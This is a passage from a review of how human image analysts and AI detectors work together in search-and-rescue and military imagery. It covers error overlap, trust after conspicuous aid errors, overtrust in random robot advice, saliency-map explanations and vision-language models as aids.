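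These miss rates only roughly indicate what an analyst would miss. Every photograph contained a target, the participants were novices who typically spent about eight seconds on each picture, and the page had no magnifier. The instructions also left participants to decide whether, for example, a van was the same type of object as a saloon car, so some of the misses and false marks were disagreements about categories.

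*Psych-Occlusion* (Russell Bernal, Cleland-Huang and Scheirer, 2024) studied a task closer to a search for a missing hiker. Online workers looked for a person in nearly 5,000 drone images of 100 actors, taken from 10 to 90 metres away with varying amounts of the body hidden. The workers had a magnifier and knew that every image contained someone. Accuracy fell as the distance grew and as more of the person was hidden.

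The researchers tested a learned detector on images from the same collection and found the same weaknesses. Beyond ten metres, it performed very poorly when more than half of the person was hidden. Since people and detectors both have trouble with small and hidden targets, they are likely to miss some of the same ones. They should share fewer misses near the edge of a picture, because a detector examines every part of the picture equally, but the results from Rhodes and colleagues suggest that people miss few targets because they are near the edge.

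Some evidence does point to differences between people and detectors. *SaRNet* (Thoreau and Wilson, 2021) used data from a search for a paraglider pilot who had disappeared in the western United States. More than 500 volunteers had looked through satellite photographs and drawn boxes around anything that might be the missing wing. The smallest objects were three or four pixels long. Thoreau and Wilson compiled 2,552 labelled images and trained detectors on 70% of them. In the images set aside for testing, a detector marked some objects that the volunteers had missed, and the paper shows examples.

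The examples look like reasonable candidates, so the detector probably noticed things that volunteers overlooked. However, there was only one missing wing, and nearly all of the objects volunteers or detectors marked were something else. The researchers don't count the missed objects. Also, a volunteer who saw an object and correctly decided it wasn't a wing would look the same in the data as one who never noticed it. The examples are therefore weak evidence that people and detectors miss different real targets.

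Showing people more candidates also takes more of their time, so a high density of candidates is practical only when the search area is small. Thoreau and Wilson considered up to 20 detections per square kilometre reasonable, and their best detector marked 42% of the objects that volunteers had boxed, averaged over rates from 0 to 20. The Missouri reviewers had one candidate for every 43 square kilometres. At 20 per square kilometre, the same part of China would produce 1.8 million candidates, and reviewing them at 1.2 seconds each would take 600 hours, about ten times as long as searching without an aid.

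### How many targets both the person and the detector miss

Error overlap, the degree to which the aid and the person fail on the same items, determines how much each can add to the other. Suppose a detector misses 16% of targets, as the one in the Wu-Murad search did on its benchmark, and a person misses 26%. The 26% is an assumption, slightly below the rates that Rhodes and colleagues measured on other images. The share of targets that both miss is:

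0.16 × q

Here q is the share of the detector's missed targets that the person also misses. If they have no misses in common, q is zero. If their errors are independent, q equals the person's overall miss rate of 26%, and the share of all targets that both miss is 4.2%. If the person misses every target the detector misses, q is 100% and the share that both miss is 16%. In that case the person adds no targets to those the detector finds, but out of every hundred targets, the detector still finds ten that the person misses.

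The detector's errors and the person's are unlikely to be independent when some targets are harder for both. Suppose that half of the targets are large and clear, and that the detector misses 4% of them and the person 6%. The other half are small or partly hidden, and the detector misses 28% of them and the person 46%. The averages are still 16% and 26%. Even if the errors are independent within each half, both miss 0.24% of the easy targets and 12.9% of the hard ones, or 6.6% of all targets.

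| How the misses are related | Missed by both | Found by at least one |
|---|---|---|
| No misses in common | 0% | 100% |
| Independent | 4% | 96% |
| Independent, but half the targets are harder for both | 7% | 93% |
| All the detector's misses are among the person's | 16% | 84% |

The figures in the last column again hold only if the person accepts every correct cue and searches as carefully as before. If the errors are independent, a person searching alone would find 74% of the targets that the detector misses. If cues made that person find a third fewer of them, as they did in the letter search by Moher and colleagues, the figure would fall to 49%. The person and the detector together would then miss about 8% of all targets, twice as many as before. A change in how people search can therefore add as many misses as a considerable overlap in errors.

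It is hard to find a study that measures this overlap by matching people's misses with a detector's, target by target, on the same overhead images. The closest evidence is the search times in the restaurant experiment, which suggest low overlap but measure people's misses only indirectly. In the Missouri study, people and a network searched the same land, but the software withheld only one site, far too few to estimate an overlap.

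*Visual-Based Person Detection for Search-and-Rescue with UAS* (Gotovac, Zelenika and colleagues, 2020) compared people with a learning algorithm. Such a comparison can reveal the overlap only if it identifies which targets each side missed, as well as how many. Hit rates of 84% and 74% alone are compatible with every row of the table.

The measurement wouldn't require a very large experiment. The official HERIDAL test images show 337 people. At the miss rates above, a person and a detector would both miss about 14 of them if their errors were independent, and 54 if the detector's misses were all among the person's. These two cases would be easy to tell apart, though detecting a small departure from independence would require more images.

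Russell Bernal and colleagues may already have collected enough data for a first estimate. They showed workers images of all 100 actors and tested their detector on images of ten of them, so a person and the detector should both have searched close to 500 of the same images. They report only averages for each distance and degree of visibility, but they have published their data, so another researcher could compare the workers' misses with the detector's, image by image.

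## Experiments on errors that people cannot predict or explain

The detector used in the search for Patricia Wu-Murad missed members of the search team who were in view, and it marked rocks and branches as people. An analyst who sees a few mistakes like these may stop using the detector, even if it is good at finding half-hidden people whom the analyst would overlook. An error count doesn't measure this effect, so researchers have to compare aids that are about equally accurate but fail in different places, or in ways that are easier or harder to predict.

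### Errors on items that people find easy

Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson (2006) ran two experiments in which people looked for targets with the help of an aid. In the first, the aid missed targets on easy trials for some people and on difficult trials for others. In the second, the aid erred either on difficult trials alone or on both easy and difficult trials, and the researchers also varied whether its errors were misses or false alarms.

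In both experiments, people who had seen the aid fail on easy trials trusted it less and disagreed with it more often on the difficult ones, where they needed it most. They also became more willing to report a target, and they did worse overall than people whose aid failed only on difficult trials. Misses and false alarms had similar effects.

People easily notice an aid's errors on easy items because they already know the right answer. On difficult items, they often can't tell whether they or the aid is wrong, so many of the aid's errors go unnoticed. People who judge an aid by the errors they notice will therefore underrate one that fails on easy items.

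A made-up example shows how much this can cost. Suppose an analyst judges 50 easy pictures and 50 difficult ones, and each of two aids is wrong on ten of the hundred:

| | Easy pictures right | Difficult pictures right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst alone | 49 | 30 | 79 |
| Aid A, which fails on difficult pictures | 50 | 40 | 90 |
| Aid B, which fails on easy pictures | 40 | 50 | 90 |
| Analyst on easy pictures, aid A on difficult ones | 49 | 40 | 89 |
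| Analyst on easy pictures, aid B on difficult ones | 49 | 50 | 99 |

Both aids are better than the analyst overall, and B is by far the better one for the analyst to work with. But the analyst will notice nearly all of B's errors and few of A's. If noticing those errors stops the analyst from following B on the difficult pictures, the total falls back to 79. Low error overlap lets an aid and a person make up for each other's errors, but it also makes the aid seem incompetent, because the person can see most of its errors.

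Other research suggests why a few conspicuous errors matter so much. According to *Learning From the Slips of Others*, the first failure that people experience with an automated system strongly influences how they use it afterwards. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* states that people often underestimate how reliable an imperfect aid is, perhaps because they expect it to be flawless.

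*Transparent systems, opaque results* explains that when a task seems hard, people may depend on an aid even where they would judge better alone. An analyst could therefore trust a detector too much when the picture is blurred, but too little after it marks an obvious rock as a target.

In a search, people notice that an aid has missed an easy target only if they look at the target themselves. Someone who has stopped searching the unmarked ground, as people did in the letter searches, can keep trusting an aid that misses trucks in the open. A false cue is harder to overlook because the box draws attention to it. Misses and false cues reduced trust about equally in the aquarium experiment by de Witte and colleagues, but the participants were counting the animals and had to look for unmarked ones.

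Distrust can also be useful. Matzen and colleagues suggested that obvious mistakes keep people alert to less obvious ones, which might help them find uncued targets. But the results from Madhavan and colleagues suggest that this alertness also leads people to reject correct advice.

### Whether people can learn when an aid fails

Distrust would do less harm if people could limit it to the cases where the aid is weak. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) tested whether people can learn to do this from experience. Online workers played a game in which they decided whether objects of various shapes, colours and sizes on an assembly line were defective. An AI system called Marvin recommended an answer for each object. The worker could accept it or press a "compute" button to get the right answer.

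Accepting a correct recommendation earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents, and computing earned nothing. At these rates, accepting pays only if Marvin is right more than 80% of the time. The researchers generated the rule for defective objects at random, so workers couldn't rely on their own judgement and had to learn when Marvin failed. Workers saw the result of each choice immediately.

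Bansal and colleagues varied two properties of Marvin's errors. One was parsimony, or how simply someone could state when Marvin failed. "Red squares" is a simpler condition than "red squares and small circles." Workers earned more when the condition was simple and less when objects had more visible features, which gave them more possible conditions to consider.

Even a simple condition took time to learn. In one worker's game, Marvin failed on every small circle. The worker lost money on a small red circle and began to override Marvin on small red circles, then lost more on small blue ones. She learned to override Marvin on those too, but accepted another wrong answer on a red one before she worked out that colour didn't matter. Most of her wrong decisions came before round 45.

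The other property was stochasticity, or how loosely the errors followed the condition. In three versions, Marvin failed only on objects that met the condition, and it failed on 100%, 85% or 70% of them. In all three, the share of workers making the best choice rose to 100% during the game. In a fourth version, Marvin failed on 85% of the objects that met the condition and 15% of those that didn't, and the share of workers making the best choice stayed close to 50%.

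The fourth result may be partly due to the payoffs. When an object didn't meet the condition, accepting Marvin's answer earned an average of only 1 cent (0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16), compared with 4 cents in the other versions. A worker who pressed "compute" every time lost very little, and so had less reason to learn the condition.

The researchers also hired only 25 workers for each version and dropped the lowest-scoring quarter to remove people who weren't trying. This would also have removed workers who tried but never worked out when Marvin failed, so the experiment probably makes learning look easier than it is.

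With these payoffs, predictable errors can make up for lower accuracy. Suppose Marvin is right on 90 of 100 objects. A worker who knows exactly when it fails can accept the 90 correct answers and earn 360 cents. If the errors are random, accepting everything earns 90 × 4 − 10 × 16, or 200 cents. A Marvin with random errors would have to be 98% accurate to earn the worker 360 cents.

Bansal and colleagues therefore advise developers to consider a slightly less accurate model if people can predict its errors better. This advice is less compelling for imagery analysis because analysts cannot get the right answer by pressing a button. They have to look again, which takes time and may not help.

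The experiment also helps to explain what makes an error opaque. Bansal and colleagues point out that an AI system's errors can seem random because the system and the person use different features, so pictures that look alike to the person may differ in the features the system uses. A network's errors could follow a strict pattern in its own features yet look to an analyst like those of the fourth Marvin, which failed more often on some objects but could fail on any of them. Analysts also have far more than a few shapes and colours to consider, and they may not learn for weeks, if ever, whether a cue was right.

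What people learn about when to trust a system can also go out of date. Bansal and colleagues describe a related experiment in which a more accurate update to an AI system made people and the system perform worse together, because the update introduced errors in cases where people had learned to trust the system. Developers who retrain a detector on new images could cause the same problem without knowing it.

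Few researchers have followed up this work. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026), a conference paper from July, says that little earlier research had compared patterns of AI errors.

### Telling people where the aid fails

Madhavan and colleagues recommended telling people about an aid's specific limitations so that they could better judge when to rely on it or on themselves. In *Is ignorance bliss*, Madhavan (2014) found that people trusted and used a new screening system more appropriately when they had background information about it, even if the system was relatively unproven.

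*The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* describes an experiment with a target recognition aid that had either a low or a high false alarm rate. The researchers kept its reliability and sensitivity constant, so only the balance between false alarms and misses changed. They expected people to have less trust in the version with more false alarms, because false alarms are easier to notice than misses, but trust didn't differ between the two versions. People trusted the aid more if they knew its false alarm rate.

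More trust is an improvement only if people had trusted the aid too little. Analysts also can't tell from a false alarm rate which cues are false, so if they know that three boxes in ten are wrong, they still have to check all ten.

*Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes that developers test an AI system on groups of similar cases and tell users how well it does on each group. For example, they might tell analysts that one of the drone detectors Venkat and Anjali tested rarely finds motionless people in earth-coloured clothes. Analysts could then look harder for people lying down. The method depends on finding groups that people can recognise, though, so it can't help much with opaque errors.

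Users could also look for a detector's weaknesses themselves. *Seeing through the Eyes of AI* (2026) gave people an augmented reality app that explained an object detector's output on the scene in front of them. They first examined how one detector searched for a television remote on a cluttered desk, then tried another that sometimes failed on salt or beans. The researchers asked them to think aloud and interviewed them afterwards. This kind of study can show whether people find the explanations useful, but it doesn't measure how many wrong cues they would reject. Unlike the app's users, an analyst with a single satellite photograph can't move an object or walk round it to see when the detector's output changes.

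### Random advice in a simulated drone mission

Random errors are an extreme case because they have no pattern to learn or describe. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) studied how people respond to random advice in a simulated drone mission.

In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight grey aerial pictures of buildings for 0.65 seconds each. A symbol on each picture marked the people there as enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed with half of their answers and disagreed with the rest, regardless of whether they were right. Participants then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. They never learned whether they had been right.

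In the first experiment, 135 students worked with a humanoid robot that was either in the room or projected. In the second, 423 people worked online with one of three virtual robots.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers changed after the robot agreed | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| Answers changed after the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
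| Final answers that were right after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The 58.3% includes wrong answers that people were right to change. The share of correct answers they reversed can be estimated by assuming that their first answers were equally accurate whether or not the robot went on to disagree. In the first experiment, 721 of every 1,000 disagreements would then have begun with a correct answer. Since people changed 583 answers and ended with 538 correct ones, they would have reversed about 383 of the 721 correct answers (53%) and 200 of the 279 wrong ones (72%).

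The same calculation for the second experiment gives reversal rates of 70% for correct answers and 62% for wrong ones. But Holbrook and colleagues found that participants were less likely to reverse correct answers in this experiment too. The 70% is unreliable because either participants' first answers were more accurate than average on the trials where the robot disagreed, or one of the published figures is wrong.

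The robot's agreement carried no information, yet it raised people's confidence by about 16 points out of 100. This resembles the 1997 radar experiment, where boxes made observers more confident but no more accurate. The robot's human appearance mattered little. In the second experiment, one version was a plain machine that gave advice in a text box, and people still changed 65.1% of their answers when it disagreed.

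Following the robot was fairly sensible given what people believed. In the second experiment, they rated its ability at the task at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85, and anyone who thinks an adviser is more accurate should generally follow it when the two disagree. They also had little chance of discovering that the robot's advice was random. A person who is right 72% of the time and an independent adviser who is right 90% of the time will disagree on about four trials in 12, and the random robot disagreed on six.

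Holbrook and colleagues say that they didn't design the task to resemble military image analysis. It tested memory rather than search. Once the symbol had disappeared, nothing in the picture could show the right answer, whereas an analyst can usually look at a cued object again. The results are therefore most relevant when a target is too small or blurred for a second look to show what it is. They are consistent with the experiment by Warden and colleagues, in which people accepted far more wrong cues when they had to compare an object with one they remembered.

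Holbrook and colleagues suggest reducing overtrust by making people deliberate before they receive the advice, or by giving it only on request. But their participants had committed to an answer before the robot responded, and still reversed more than half of their answers when it disagreed. Kunar's participants benefited from searching for cancers before they saw the aid's cues, perhaps because they could look at the image again.

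People don't defer to machines on everything. In *Robots in the moral loop*, participants who received a robot's advice on military moral dilemmas often said they distrusted it, though people may still follow advice they say they distrust.

### Heat maps and other explanations

If people can't predict a detector's errors, an explanation of each output might help them catch the errors as they occur. A common form of explanation for images is the saliency map, a heat map of the areas that most influenced a network's output. If a network labels a shape as a launcher, but the heat map shows that it relied mainly on a shadow beside the shape, the analyst has a reason to reject the label.

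An experiment on explanations has to measure separately how people treat correct and wrong cues. Suppose an aid produces 80 correct cues and 20 wrong ones. The table shows two ways in which an explanation could raise the number of right decisions from 70 to 80:

| | No explanation | People reject more wrong cues | People accept more cues of every kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct cues accepted | 60 of 80 | 66 of 80 | 78 of 80 |
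| Wrong cues accepted | 10 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Right decisions | 70 | 80 | 80 |
| d' | 0.67 | 1.46 | 0.68 |

In the last column, people are no better at telling correct cues from wrong ones. They make more right decisions only because most cues are correct. If most cues were wrong, as in the searches for restaurants and missile sites, they would do worse than before.

Public experiments that make this comparison with explanations on overhead imagery are hard to find. They are needed, since Morrison and colleagues (2023) list assessing building damage from satellite images among the tasks on which people and AI systems already work together. The evidence below comes from other kinds of images and decisions, so it is only indirect.

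*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviews 68 user studies of saliency maps. The maps sometimes improved people's performance, but they often made no difference or made it worse. In tasks that focused on the AI system, the maps usually helped only when the system's output was wrong. In tasks that focused on the image, as an analyst's work does, benefits were less common and usually appeared only when the output was correct.

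This is discouraging for analysts, because they most need help when the output is wrong. The review's results are closer to heat maps making people accept more cues of every kind than to heat maps helping people reject wrong ones, though the review doesn't establish this. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2025), the journal version, adds that the AI system's accuracy strongly affected the results, while the type of explanation had surprisingly little effect.

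One reason may be that a heat map often repeats what a box already shows. If a network mistakes a rock for a person, the map will probably highlight the rock. The analyst learns which part of the image the network used, but not why the rock resembled a person. A map should be more useful when the network has relied on something near the object, such as a shadow or a road.

Wazzan, Wright and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to match images with or without visual explanations. The explanations changed neither performance nor confidence, so the study found no overall sign that they helped people reject wrong matches. People who knew more about AI did better at the task but relied on the explanations less.

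*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reports a more hopeful result for decision-support systems. More transparent advice helped people use automation accurately, while information about the system's confidence did not. Accurate use includes rejecting wrong advice as well as accepting correct advice, so this is closer to what an analyst needs. However, in the cancer search described earlier, people did worse with a more transparent aid. Explanations evidently don't have one consistent effect, and neither result can safely be applied to satellite photographs.

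Explanations also take time to read. Bansal and colleagues warn that checking an explanation can take as long as doing the task from scratch. In the Missouri study, five more seconds per candidate would have added almost three hours to a review that took the novices 42 minutes.

### Vision-language models as aids

A vision-language model gives a written answer to a question about a picture. An analyst could ask one whether a photograph shows a missile launcher, then ask it to explain its answer. The explanation might be easier to check than a heat map if it names something visible, such as four launch pads around a central building. But the model can also describe pads that aren't there, and a fluent description might persuade a tired analyst.

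Experiments that use such a model as the aid for overhead imagery are also hard to find. The nearest evidence is indirect and comes from *Believing without Seeing* (2025), in which researchers asked people who could not see the pictures to judge whether a vision-language model's answers were correct. The researchers compared how different scores for the quality of the model's explanations affected people's decisions.

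The researchers measured over-reliance, which is how often people believed a wrong answer, and under-reliance, which is how often they doubted a correct one. Together, these measures could distinguish people who reject more wrong answers from people who accept more answers, right or wrong. But if over-reliance is a share of all answers, it also depends on how often the model errs. For example, if the model is wrong 5% of the time, a person who believes every wrong answer has an over-reliance of only 5%.

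The researchers excluded "unsure" answers when calculating accuracy. This could make a score look more useful than it is if people who see it answer "unsure" on the hardest cases. An analyst who is unsure still has to decide whether to report the object.

The people in this experiment couldn't see the picture, so they were more like readers of a written report than like analysts, who can compare the model's description with the picture. That comparison should make false descriptions easier to catch when the target is large and clear. When the target is a few blurred pixels, an analyst may have little more to go on than someone who can't see the picture.
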